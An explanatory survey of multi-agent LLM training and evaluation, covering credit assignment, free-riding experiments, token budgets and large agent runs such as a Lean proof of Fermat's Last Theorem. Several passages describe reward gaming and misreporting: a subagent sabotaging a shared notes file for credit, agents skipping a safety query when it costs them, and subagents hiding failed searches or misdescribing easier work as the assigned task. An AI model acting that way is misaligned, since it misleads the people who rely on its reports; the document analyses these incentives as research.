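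Joint training took a lot of compute even at this scale. The run took about 3,000 hours on H100 processors, and generating rollouts took nearly 90% of the time in each training step. Training also became very unstable when subagents could start subagents of their own, so Xu and colleagues had to prevent this.

*Mosaic* (October 2026) argues that models trained on single sessions are poorly matched to workflows in which an agent works over several sessions, and proposes reinforcement learning across sessions.

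### Why a shared baseline can destabilise training

GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the group's average. In a team, that average can be the wrong baseline for a particular role, because some agents act mostly in rollouts that go badly. A search agent, for example, may act once when a question is going well and many times when the team is stuck.

Four rollouts that score 1, 1, 1 and 0 have a mean reward of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. If the search agent acts once in one of the successful rollouts and four times in the failed one, the mean reward over its five actions is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

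| Search agent's advantage | Group baseline | Its own baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Action in the successful rollout | +0.58 | +2.00 |
| Each action in the failed rollout | −1.73 | −0.50 |
| Average over the five actions | −1.27 | 0 |
| Average squared advantage | 2.47 | 1 |

With the group baseline, training mostly discourages whatever the search agent does. It also makes larger changes, because the size of an update grows with the squared advantage. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, derive the factor by which an agent's squared updates grow:

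(σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)²) / σ²

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the group, and μ_k and σ_k are the same statistics for agent k's actions. In the example, the factor is (0.16 + 0.3025) / 0.1875 = 2.47. The result omits a term for the correlation between the reward and the agent's text, which the researchers found to be small. They bring the factor back to 1 by giving each agent its own baseline.

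One experiment trained a search team in which one agent decides whether the evidence is sufficient, another searches, and a third writes the answer. When each role had its own copy of Qwen2.5-7B, the team trained with ordinary GRPO learned to stop calling the search agent. It averaged 28.0 over seven benchmarks, compared with 42.1 for a single trained agent. With a separate baseline for each agent, the team averaged 43.8.

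That collapse accounts for most of the paper's headline result, a 15.2% relative improvement on search tasks. In the other three search set-ups, the improvement was about 5%, close to the 5.6% on mathematics. Separate baselines therefore seem to help modestly in most cases and protect against an occasional collapse. They don't solve credit assignment, since each agent is still rewarded for the team's result whether or not it contributed.

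### Poor work in a winning rollout

Suppose three subagents each look up one company's revenue. One guesses without opening the accounts, but the orchestrator finds the correct figure in another subagent's report and answers correctly. MATPO and WideSeek-R1 would give the guess the same positive advantage as the other subagents' lookups.

Training over many rollouts corrects such errors only slowly. Suppose a subagent checks its figure half the time and guesses otherwise, and the team succeeds in 60% of rollouts when the subagent checks and 50% when it guesses. The average success rate is 55%, so checking earns an average advantage of +0.05, before dividing by the standard deviation. But the advantage in any single rollout is +0.45 if the team succeeds and −0.55 if it fails. It takes roughly 100 rollouts with a checked figure for the random error in the measured average advantage to fall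 to 0.05, the size of the benefit itself. In a larger team, each subagent usually affects the outcome less, so more rollouts are needed.

Xu and colleagues use a shared reward for the orchestrator and subagents, even though it cannot be used to tell which of them caused a failure. They prefer it because more complicated schemes give models more to exploit.

### Dividing one result between two subagents

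The alternative is to estimate what each agent contributed. Suppose an orchestrator can use subagent A, subagent B, both or neither:

| Subagents used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| A only | 0.2 |
| B only | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.9 |

One measure is an agent's marginal contribution to the full team, which is how far the success rate falls without it. For A this is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and for B it is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. These add up to 1.2, more than the team's 0.9, because the 0.3 that A and B produce only in combination is counted in full for each of them.

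The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids this double counting. It averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join the team. A adds 0.2 if it joins first and 0.5 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.35. B adds 0.4 or 0.7, so its value is 0.55. The two values add up to 0.9.

Marginal contributions and Shapley values differ most when agents duplicate each other's work. If A and B each find the one fact needed for the answer, removing either agent changes nothing, so each has a marginal contribution of zero but a Shapley value of 0.5. Rewarding only marginal contributions therefore gives agents no individual credit for confirming each other's findings.

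Exact Shapley values take a lot of compute because they require the success rate of every possible team. Ten subagents form 1,024 teams, and each team's success rate takes several runs to estimate. Marginal contributions require success rates only for the full team and the ten teams with one subagent missing.

### What it costs to measure contributions

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, is named after Shapley values but uses marginal contributions. After a rollout, it hides one subagent's report and checks whether the final answer is still correct. The subagent's credit is +1 if the answer was right only with its report, −1 if it was right only without it, and 0 if the report made no difference. The total reward weights this credit and the team's result equally and adds a small bonus for valid tool calls. The orchestrator's credit is proportional to the average of its subagents'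 credits, with negative credits counted as zero.

SHARP averaged 32.6 over the same four benchmarks, compared with 30.8 for MATPO. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, accuracy was 47.0% without individual credit, 47.6% with credit for the orchestrator only, 48.0% with credit for the subagents only, and 50.8% with both. The test set has only 200 questions, so the gain from using both is seven or eight questions.

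The credits show that even after training, only 13.0% of subagents changed a wrong answer to a right one, and 4.4% did the reverse. The remaining five in six did not affect whether the answer was right, although some may have confirmed something another agent also found.

Grading errors can also make credits inaccurate. In the paper's example of a harmful subagent, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The subagent correctly reported that formal parties did not exist yet, and the orchestrator answered accordingly. Without that report, the orchestrator answered "Democratic-Republican", which the grading evidently counted as right, so the subagent received a negative credit for an accurate report.

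Measuring credit for every subagent nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. But the finished system used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100, and in a heavily used product this saving could outweigh the extra training.

Removing an agent is one way to measure its contribution. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trace Is the State* that removal partly measures the value of having an agent there at all, because an agent that normally reads a report behaves differently when the report is missing. This affects *Who Deserves the Reward?* and *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), in which the comparison comes from one agent solving the problem without its partner's notes. The distortion can make comparisons between agents misleading, though it doesn't change which of an agent's possible messages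 looks best.

C3 estimates the value of a message by replacing it with another that the same agent might have written at that point, and then running the rest of the team to the end of the task. Suppose one plan leads to success in three out of four continuations and an alternative in one out of four. The first plan gets a score of 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5 and the alternative gets −0.5. C3 was the only method in Zhang's May 2026 collection that explicitly estimated the value of single messages this way.

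Chen and colleagues trained a team of two Qwen3-4B agents, one that plans and one that solves, on mathematics problems. Trained with C3, the team scored 82.8% on the benchmark MATH500 under a tight limit of 512 tokens. Under the same limit, a method that gave both agents one score for the whole rollout reached 74.5%, and one that used a trained model to predict the value of each decision reached 69.3%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and a partly different set of benchmarks, C3 improved on the untrained team by 2.3 points and the prediction method by 1.2, so C3's advantage may be much smaller when agents have more tokens to reason with.

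Replaying can even reduce computation in a small team. For each problem, C3 generated two plans and four solutions per plan, a total of ten messages. Eight separate rollouts, each with its own plan and solution, would need 16. In the long setting, C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than the prediction method.

Rankings of the alternatives for the opening message were less reliable in larger teams. The researchers split the continuations into two halves and measured how closely the halves agreed on the ranking, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 none. Agreement was 0.64 for the two-agent team, 0.28 for a team with a planner, two parallel solvers and an agent that combined their work, and 0.01 for a chain of ten agents. Random error grew somewhat, but agreement fell mainly because the choice of opening message made little difference to the result. With four alternatives for each message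 and four continuations of each alternative, crediting all ten messages in the chain would take 160 partial reruns per task.

C3 also requires a system that can return exactly to an earlier point. That is easy when agents only exchange text, but hard when a subagent has sent an email or edited a live database.

### How individual credit can create rivals

An agent's marginal contribution is the team's result minus the result the team would get without that agent. If the agent can't influence the result the team would get without it, it can raise its marginal contribution only by improving the team's actual result. Under that condition, rewarding marginal contributions keeps the agents' interests aligned, as a shared team reward does.

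A subagent's interests begin to diverge from the principal's if it can influence the success rate the others would reach without it. Suppose subagent A deletes a useful source from a shared notes file, so that B's success rate alone falls from 0.4 to 0.3 while the two together still reach 0.9. A's marginal contribution rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The Shapley values also shift, to 0.40 for A and 0.50 for B, so A gains credit at B's expense without helping the principal.

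Credit can also go to the wrong agent without any sabotage. Suppose subagent A identifies a company, the orchestrator puts the name in subagent B's brief, and B finds the company's revenue. To measure A's contribution, SHARP hides A's report but leaves B's unchanged. The orchestrator may still answer correctly, in which case A gets no credit for a step the team needed. Training this way rewards subagents less for work that other subagents build on. C3 would rerun B after changing A's message, so A's credit would include the effect on B.

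SHARP gives the orchestrator a similar incentive. The orchestrator earns more credit when its subagents are indispensable, so it could gain by delegating a question it can already answer and then relying on the report. The equal weight on the team's result limits this gain. These incentives follow from the formulas, and a trained model may or may not learn to act on them.

A subagent may free-ride if work reduces its own reward and it receives only part of the team's gain. For example, checking a report might reduce a subagent's reward by 0.10 and raise the team's reward by 0.15. If the subagent receives the full team reward, it gains by checking. If it receives half, checking adds only 0.075, which is less than the 0.10 it loses, so it does better to leave the check to another subagent. Economists call this moral hazard in teams, after work by Bengt Holmström.

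### Do language models respond to private costs?

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, July 2026) turns Holmström's problem into a text game. Each agent must choose among options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only another agent can make a query to find out which one and post a warning, but an agent that queries gives up the chance to answer a question of its own for a reward.

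In the two-agent version, answering that question is worth 0.35, choosing correctly at the end is worth 0.15, and each agent gets another 0.50 if both choose correctly. Querying subtracts k from an agent's reward. If both agents query, each gets 0.15 + 0.50 − k = 0.65 − k. If neither does, each gets 0.35. But an agent that stays with its own question while its partner queries gets 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50. So when k is between 0.15 and 0.30, both agents do better if both query than if neither does, but either can gain by staying with its own question while the other queries.

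The models differed widely in this range. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol queried 98.9% of the time at a cost of 0.15, 70.0% at 0.30 and only 4.4% at 0.40, so it kept helping at many costs where free-riding would have given it a higher payoff. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 still queried 45.6% of the time at 0.30, while Claude Fable 5 had already fallen to 5.6% at 0.15. Each percentage comes from 45 episodes.

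To isolate the model's private incentive to query, Malenfant ran a larger experiment with a partner scripted so that a query always led to team success, and varied the model's share of the team's reward. With a total team reward of 1, querying gives the model more reward than not querying only if its share exceeds 0.35 plus the penalty for querying. With a penalty of 0.10, the share must exceed 0.45, although the team gains from the query at any share.

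Each model made 3,015 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the private incentive almost exactly. It never queried when it would lose 0.05 by doing so, and always did when it would gain 0.05. It switched at a share that differed from the predicted one by 0.013 on average. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra behaved similarly. Opus 4.8 also switched near the predicted point, but it queried in 46.3% of the decisions where querying would make it lose.

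Fable 5 queried in 97.9% of such decisions. It understood the payoffs perfectly, and in its written reasoning it sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first. In the first experiment, however, it rarely queried once the cost reached 0.15. A model's willingness to help when doing so lowers its own payoff can evidently depend heavily on the setup.

These agents were peers without an orchestrator, and the experiments varied the payoffs without training the models on them. The results show that some models free-ride when the payoffs favour it, but not that training a team with individual credit would make its subagents free-ride.

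Malenfant also tested optimising for team success alone. GEPA, which rewrites a model's prompt after reviewing its earlier attempts and scores, raised the team success of another model, Muse Spark 1.1, from 22.2% to 100%, but the share of queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the original game, the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one, and the agents had learned to avoid it without asking anyone. When Malenfant removed that pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, to zero.

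His alternative, CREDIT, compares episodes that look identical but contain different hidden dangers, and replays them with and without the query. A prompt scores well only if the query affects the outcome. In tests on five models, the resulting agents kept relying on queries even when the pattern changed. Muse Spark 1.1 and Opus 4.8 then completed the full sequence of querying, warning and choosing almost every time, while the smaller open models often failed to act on the warnings they received.

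## What parallel teams gain over a single model, and what they cost

A team of agents can outscore a single model without cooperating well, because it usually reads more, writes more and makes more attempts. Anthropic's research system of June 2025 beat a single agent by more than 90% on the company's internal tests, according to *Das Claude-Kollektiv*, an article in the German technology magazine t3n. Anthropic attributed most of the gain to the amount of computation. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, which made it economical only for valuable tasks.

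The 90% figure compares the team with a single agent, while the 15-fold figure compares the team's token use with that of a chat. A single agent doing research also uses more tokens than a chat, so the team used less than 15 times as many tokens as that agent. Neither figure shows what the single agent would have scored with as many tokens as the team.

Running more agents can raise the success rate a great deal, even if the agents never cooperate. Suppose one agent answers a hard search question correctly half the time. A team of four working separately will use four times the tokens and succeed 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94% of the time, if the agents' failures are unrelated and the orchestrator recognises the right answer. If the agents all fail on the same questions, the team's success rate stays at 50%. Copies of one model probably fall somewhere between these two rates.

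### Giving a team and a single agent the same budget

We can tell whether a team's gains come from coordination or from extra computation only if the total budget is fixed. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) treats this as a choice between giving one agent the whole budget (scaling up) and dividing it among many (scaling out). The better choice depends partly on how quickly a single agent improves with more computation, which the paper describes with an exponent β. If an agent's error is proportional to x^−β, where x is its share of the budget, then cutting that share to a quarter multiplies the error by 4^β. The error grows by only 15% when β = 0.1, which three more agents could easily make up for, but it quadruples when β = 1.

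The broadest comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none newer than 2025. Teams and single agents had the same prompts and tools. Each team member got fewer rounds of work, and the single agent got more to compensate. For teams with an orchestrator, the average results were:

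| Benchmark | Single agent | Orchestrator with subagents | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | about 32% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
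| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among subagents. One can read the regulatory news about a merger while a second goes through the company's filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. Crafting in Minecraft is harder to divide because each step depends on the last. To make one kind of stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. The team gave the recipe to one subagent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Delegating the first two jobs was pointless because the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

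Difficulty doesn't explain the contrast, since Kim and colleagues gave the two benchmarks almost the same complexity score (0.41 and 0.42). Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all six benchmarks and four team designs, but that average is a poor guide to any particular task because the results ranged from 81% better to 70% worse.

In another design, the agents never communicated and a final step joined their outputs, which helps isolate what the orchestrator contributed. This team still beat the single agent by 57% on the finance tasks, so most of the orchestrated team's gain there came from working in parallel. On web research, the uncoordinated team did 35% worse than the single agent and the orchestrated team matched the single agent, so orchestration made up for the loss from splitting up the work but produced no net gain.

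It is unclear how equal the token budgets were. The paper describes total tokens as matched, but it also reports overheads of 58% to 515% for the teams, or 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's tokens. If the teams used that many more tokens, the extra tokens may explain part of the finance gain, and the losses elsewhere are worse than they appear because they occurred despite the larger budget.

Kim and colleagues also estimated that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks, because there is less left to gain while the coordination overhead stays the same. Their results include large exceptions, and whether the work can be divided seems to matter more than how good the single agent is. Single agents scored well below 45% on Terminal-Bench, yet adding an orchestrator lowered the score. On the finance tasks, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone and 79% in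 orchestrated teams.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. In the multi-agent team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent looked up and changed records, and a third advised on company policy. The three mostly took turns, so the design tested specialisation more than parallel work. Yang and Shi used the same model for the team and the single agent in each comparison, and ran about 7,950 conversations across six fairly small models.

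The team's agents shared a limit on the tokens they wrote, including hidden reasoning, based on the single agent's usage. The limit did not count tokens the agents read. In a pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so a limit on total tokens would mostly have penalized the team for reading the same prompts several times. Counting only written tokens therefore favored the team.

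The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and business, and tied in the other. Across the 12 combinations in the main analysis, it scored 28 points lower on average. Without the ceiling, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens. The tie became a 10-point win for the team when a different model played the customer, so results in such tests can depend on the choice of that model.

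This team also had a serious design flaw. The orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and when it ordered a change to a record, the database agent failed to follow the order exactly about three quarters of the time. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not repeat the main experiment with it. Their results are strong evidence against this team, but weaker evidence against customer service teams in general.

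They also summarise two other comparisons from 2026. Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens, and found the single agent best, or tied for best, at every budget except the smallest. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that automatically designed teams mostly did worse than sampling five answers from one model and taking the most common, and cost up to ten times as much.

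Training could change these results. Kim and colleagues tested only prompted teams, as did Yang and Shi, and in Xu and colleagues' experiments, joint training helped a multi-agent team make use of more subagents. A convincing test would train both the team and the single agent and give both the same number of tokens at test time.

### What teams cost in money

A team can use more tokens than a single model and still cost less, because token prices differ between models. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's tests, a team in which Claude Fable 5 planned and Sonnet 5 subagents did the work reached 96% of Fable 5's solo performance on BrowseComp at 46% of the cost. Each subagent kept its own cache, so reusing text it had already processed cost less than the full price.

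With the roles reversed, Sonnet 5 did the work and called Fable 5 for advice about once per task. This setup reached 92% of Fable 5's performance on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, at 63% of the cost.

These percentages compare the team only with Fable 5 working alone. If Sonnet 5 alone had reached 90% of Fable 5's score, most of the saving would come from using a cheaper model, and the planner would have added only a few points. The models are also no longer current. *Which Claude model should you build with?* (Osmani, 2026) includes Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5 in its November 2026 line-up, and the best division of labour may have changed with their prices and abilities.

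*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in tests on application development, adding agents of the same kind reduced the average number of tokens per agent until the team had about eight agents, then increased it. Total token use rose throughout. The low point at about eight agents is specific to those tasks and that workflow, and other projects have used many more agents.

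In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 Claude agents wrote a C compiler from scratch. Carlini puts the cost at $20,000 over nearly 2,000 sessions, or about $10 per session. The compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could compile the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor. No agent attempted the same compiler alone for comparison, so the project can't show how much the team helped.

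### A thousand agents on one project

The same gap affects the prototype operating system that Claude Fable 5.2 and its more than 1,000 subagents built in eight days. They started from an empty folder and wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). The system starts up on a laptop and has a windowed interface, file storage, network drivers and an installer. The result is good evidence that very large teams can now produce a working system from interdependent parts.

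Anthropic has described another large run in much more detail. In September 2026, it published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. Dozens of agents had worked on it for 11 days under a researcher's direction. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second attempt, in which 1,000 agents finished the job in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. Anthropic's launch announcement rounds this to 30 hours.

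| | September run | November run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Tokens written | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | about one seventh of that |
| Coordination | specialised platform and a researcher | shared database and an orchestrator |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $40 per million output tokens, so 2 billion output tokens would cost about $80,000. This excludes the cost of the tokens the agents read as input.

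The 1,000 agents were one orchestrator and 999 helpers. Each had a virtual machine without internet access and its own branch of the project's code. They all shared a database, where they claimed tasks, exchanged notes and logged finished work. The researchers told the orchestrator to split up the problem and the helpers to expect work from it, but left the rest of the organisation to the agents.

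*Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, describes how the orchestrator used this freedom. In the first ten minutes, it set up five database tables for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and completed work. It then put 16 or 17 helpers on each of the 60 statements the team had to prove. After about 27 minutes, the team had proved three. The orchestrator postponed 47 others that the helpers considered too hard for the time available and moved nearly all the helpers to the remaining ten. The team proved those ten in about 70 minutes. Later, the helpers increasingly created and claimed subtasks without waiting for orders.

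The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which the classical proof relies on. One agent had put the chance of finishing it below 1%. The orchestrator eventually assigned it about 750 helpers, which broke it into a tree of 2,418 subtasks up to ten levels deep. They finished after 28.4 hours, and Lean confirmed the whole proof 18 minutes later. This one theorem therefore held up the run almost to the end, just as the slowest subagent holds up a small team.

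In earlier runs where all the agents shared one machine, more than half of those with 100 agents had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. In early attempts at the September proof, agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively, until the researchers moved them to a platform that kept a graph of every statement and the smaller statements it depended on.

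People still contributed important material to the November run. They supplied a list of 60 statements, 59 of which were milestones on the way to the theorem, along with the definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 results already proved in September. By writing the list, they had already made the first and broadest split of the problem. The harness also sent the orchestrator 19 automatic reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going.

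The saving in tokens can't be attributed to the larger team, because the model, the tools, the starting material and the number of agents all changed between the two runs. The saving in time is easier to attribute to team size, since a thousand agents working for 28.7 hours add up to 28,700 hours, more than three years for one agent at the same pace. That overstates the gain somewhat, because some agents must have waited or duplicated work, but a single agent could not have finished in close to 30 hours.

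The orchestrator allocated work skillfully in this run. It noticed which parts were too hard for the moment, reassigned groups of helpers the size of human teams, and returned to the difficult parts later. Trust mattered much less than it would in most teams. Every statement was precise and Lean rejected any wrong proof, so no helper had to judge whether another's result was sound, whereas research reports and business plans have no such checker.

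### Forty-five agents looking for bugs

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) came closer to testing coordination itself by comparing two ways to find security vulnerabilities, both using the model Claude Mythos Preview. One method assigned independent agents to separate parts of the code. The other gave 45 agents the same prompt, their own virtual machines and a shared forum, and let them choose where to search in 15 open-source projects. These agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new.

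| | Independent agents | Coordinating team |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Tokens per vulnerability | about 310,000 | about 102,000 |

Anthropic judges that the team and the independent agents used a comparable number of tokens per vulnerability found in the core code, where the independent agents had to search. Overall, the team found nearly 13 times as many vulnerabilities with about four times the tokens, or roughly three times as many per token, but about half of them were outside the core code.

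The team may have been somewhat more efficient than the independent agents in the core code, but the experiment can't establish it. Dividing all 27 million of the team's tokens by its roughly 133 finds there gives about 200,000 tokens per find, and the real figure must be lower because the team used some of its tokens elsewhere. The independent agents' figure is based on only 21 finds, so chance alone could easily move it anywhere from 200,000 to 500,000.

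Much of the reported gain could come from freedom to search where bugs are easiest to find, which doesn't require a team. Coordination may also have helped, since the agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of vulnerability. To measure coordination's effect, Anthropic would need a third group of 45 agents with the same freedom and budget but no forum. The choice of model also made a large difference. The same arrangement with Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 vulnerabilities.

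The two methods found only 12 vulnerabilities in common, and Anthropic calls them largely complementary. But the team found 254 vulnerabilities that the independent agents missed, while the independent agents found only nine that the team missed.

Agents can hunt for bugs in parallel because a bug missed by one doesn't damage another's search. Teams did badly when Anthropic had them build a game whose parts depended on one another. Another Anthropic experiment directly measured how much dividing information among agents harms their decisions. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, but each agent also held facts no other agent had, which together favoured the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

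A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models tested 17% to 36% of the time, over 400 decisions per model. Extra tokens can't explain why the groups did worse, since each group as a whole had the same facts as the single agent. Anthropic designed the task to mislead groups, so ordinary teams will usually lose less accuracy. The groups in the test had no orchestrator, but an orchestrator that reads only short reports could make the same mistake.

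## Which cooperative skills the training rewards

A team's score can rise without its members getting better at every part of teamwork. The table lists seven skills that orchestrators and subagents use, along with a reward that should strengthen each one and a way for a model to earn that reward without having the skill.

| Skill | Reward that should strengthen it | How to earn the reward without the skill |
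|---|---|---|
| Splitting work | Results of one split compared with other splits of the same task, minus costs | Start extra subagents, if the costs leave them out |
| Writing a brief | The subagent's success with this brief compared with other briefs | Assign only trivial tasks |
| Reporting compactly | The team's result, minus a charge for length | Leave out doubts and failures |
| Following an assignment | A judge's rating of the finished subtask | Do an easier task and describe it as the assigned one |
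| Checking a report | The team's result on tasks where some reports are wrong | Accept everything, if most reports are right |
| Reconciling reports | A correct answer from conflicting reports | Ignore the reports and solve the task again |
| Sharing resources | The team's result when files, machines or budgets are scarce | Stay away from anything another agent uses |

The evidence that training improves these skills is strongest for reconciling reports and weakest for sharing resources.

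### Splitting the work

A correct answer is weak evidence that the orchestrator divided the task well. *OrchestraBench* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three-step arithmetic problems of the form (3 + 5) × (9 − 2), which it solved either by planning the steps or in one go. It got every answer right both ways, so an outcome reward would score the two approaches the same. But it produced all the partial results that an orchestrator could delegate or check when it planned, and only 37% of them when it worked in one go.

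*Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) gives the planner separate training signals for splitting a task and for then deciding how the agents should work together on the parts, for instance whether one should review another's work. In training, the planner tries several splits of each task and several collaboration plans for each split. A split's score is the average result over its plans, while training compares each plan only with other plans for the same split. If one split succeeds with three of its four plans and another with one of four, they score 0.75 and 0.25, and training favours the first split even though one of its plans failed.

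The same work includes a warning that a model rewarded only for quality will tend to make more calls, because heavier collaboration often improves results a little.

The rewards in *E³-Orch* also depend on how a plan splits the task, but they score the order of the subtasks as well. A higher score therefore wouldn't show that the splits had improved.

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks of eight kinds. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had trained to delegate, kept the most subagents running at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number of subagents. Kimi averaged 32.8 points overall, compared with 50.5 for GPT-5.4 and about 40 for three other open models. On bulk downloads, a type of task Moonshot had used in training, Kimi scored 36.5 and GPT-5.4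 scored 87.8.

These results don't show what the training taught Kimi, because there was no untrained Kimi for comparison. They do raise doubts about how well its skill carries over to a new setting. Gao and colleagues hid part of each task from the orchestrator, barred it from using tools and gave it subagents from other companies, whereas Moonshot had trained Kimi with subagents based on its own model. Zhang argues that a harness determines what a model reads and which actions it can take, so training through a different harness in practice produces a different agent.

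### Writing briefs and reports

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, show how much can go wrong when an orchestrator turns a question into a brief. They asked for lists of simple facts, such as the publication years of five books or the growth rates of four countries. A single agent could search the web itself, while an orchestrator had to rely on subagents running the same model with the same search tool. Some of the facts were old enough for the models to have learned in training, and others dated from after their training data ended.

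| Accuracy | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Orchestrator that had to delegate | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Orchestrator that could choose | 0.74 | 0.64 |

The averages cover four models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The teams did worse on newer facts even though they could run up to twice as many searches. GPT-5 lost the most accuracy. On growth rates for 2025, it fell from 0.89 when working alone to 0.35 when it had to delegate.

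One cause was that orchestrators added details to their briefs that the user had not supplied, and these details were often wrong when they involved newer facts. For example, when asked about a book called *The Calamity Club*, one orchestrator assumed it was a film and told its subagent to find the release year.

An outcome reward could discourage the orchestrator from adding such guesses, but only if the training questions go beyond what it already knows. On familiar facts, its guesses would usually be right and might even help. Porchestra, which learns from subagents' requests for help, would also have trouble learning to avoid this mistake, because a subagent with a clear brief to find a film may have no reason to ask for help.

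Better briefs may have contributed to the gains from Porchestra and from Ruan and colleagues' fine-tuned orchestrator. But both gains were measured in task scores, which also depend on how many attempts the orchestrator makes and how it uses the results.

Subagents also left problems out of their reports. One could not open a World Bank page because the site blocked automated visitors. The subagent didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that ran into the same block. Stojanovska and colleagues tried telling subagents to report such failures, but this helped little.

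Only joint training can teach subagents to report better. A shared outcome reward gives them some incentive to include what the orchestrator needs. Rewarding the reports directly is riskier. Zhang describes models that write longer messages to earn more credit when a judge scores their writing. A length penalty would counter this, but subagents may lose the least reward by leaving out that a search failed.

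In *Who Deserves the Reward?*, the team trained with individual credit used about 9% fewer tokens per question. This is consistent with more concise communication, but the total includes tokens used for searching and reasoning as well as for reports.

### Following an assignment

M-GRPO rewards this skill most directly, since half of the subagent's reward comes from a judge's rating of its subtask. In WideSeek-R1, the team's score rose even when only the subagents used the trained model. This is some evidence that the skill improved, but the subagents may just have been better at searching.

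A subagent can also follow its brief perfectly and still fail the user. In one of Anthropic's test systems for Claude Opus 5, subagents see the orchestrator's brief but never the original request, so they cannot tell when the brief departs from it. The subagent that looked for the film did what its brief asked. Rewarding obedience more strongly would make such errors harder to catch, unless subagents also learned to question a doubtful brief. In the 1,000-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the researchers told helpers to check with the orchestrator when a task was unclear, according to Martin and colleagues.

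### Learning to adopt a subagent's answer

Suppose a subagent's reports are right 95% of the time and each answer depends on one report. An orchestrator that accepts every report loses 5 percentage points of accuracy. If checking reports made more than 5% of rollouts run out of steps before finishing, an outcome reward would favour never checking.

In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) saw a model learn to do something close to this. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B on six kinds of chess task, with the chess engine Lc0 as a frozen subagent. The engine plays far better than the language model, but its top-ranked move is often the wrong answer to the task. For example, to predict a weak player's move, the model has to expect mistakes.

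The model could query the engine about the current position or a hypothetical one. In the verbal version, it received text listing the engine's top moves with their probabilities and estimated values. In the other version, it also received 32 tokens computed from the engine's internal activations, which hold much more information about the position than the text. Both versions used the same prompt, reward and training recipe.

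GPT-4o then sorted 500 episodes per task and version into five strategies. With text alone, the model adopted the engine's top recommendation in 62% to 76% of episodes, depending on the task, including on tasks where copying the engine is a poor approach.

With the additional tokens, the model changed its strategy depending on the task. It still followed the engine in 65% of ordinary-play episodes. When predicting human moves, it most often consulted the engine and then chose a different move (48%). When writing commentary, it most often tried a hypothetical move and queried the engine about the result (40%).

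| | Text only | Text and internal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Human moves predicted correctly | 45% | 53% |
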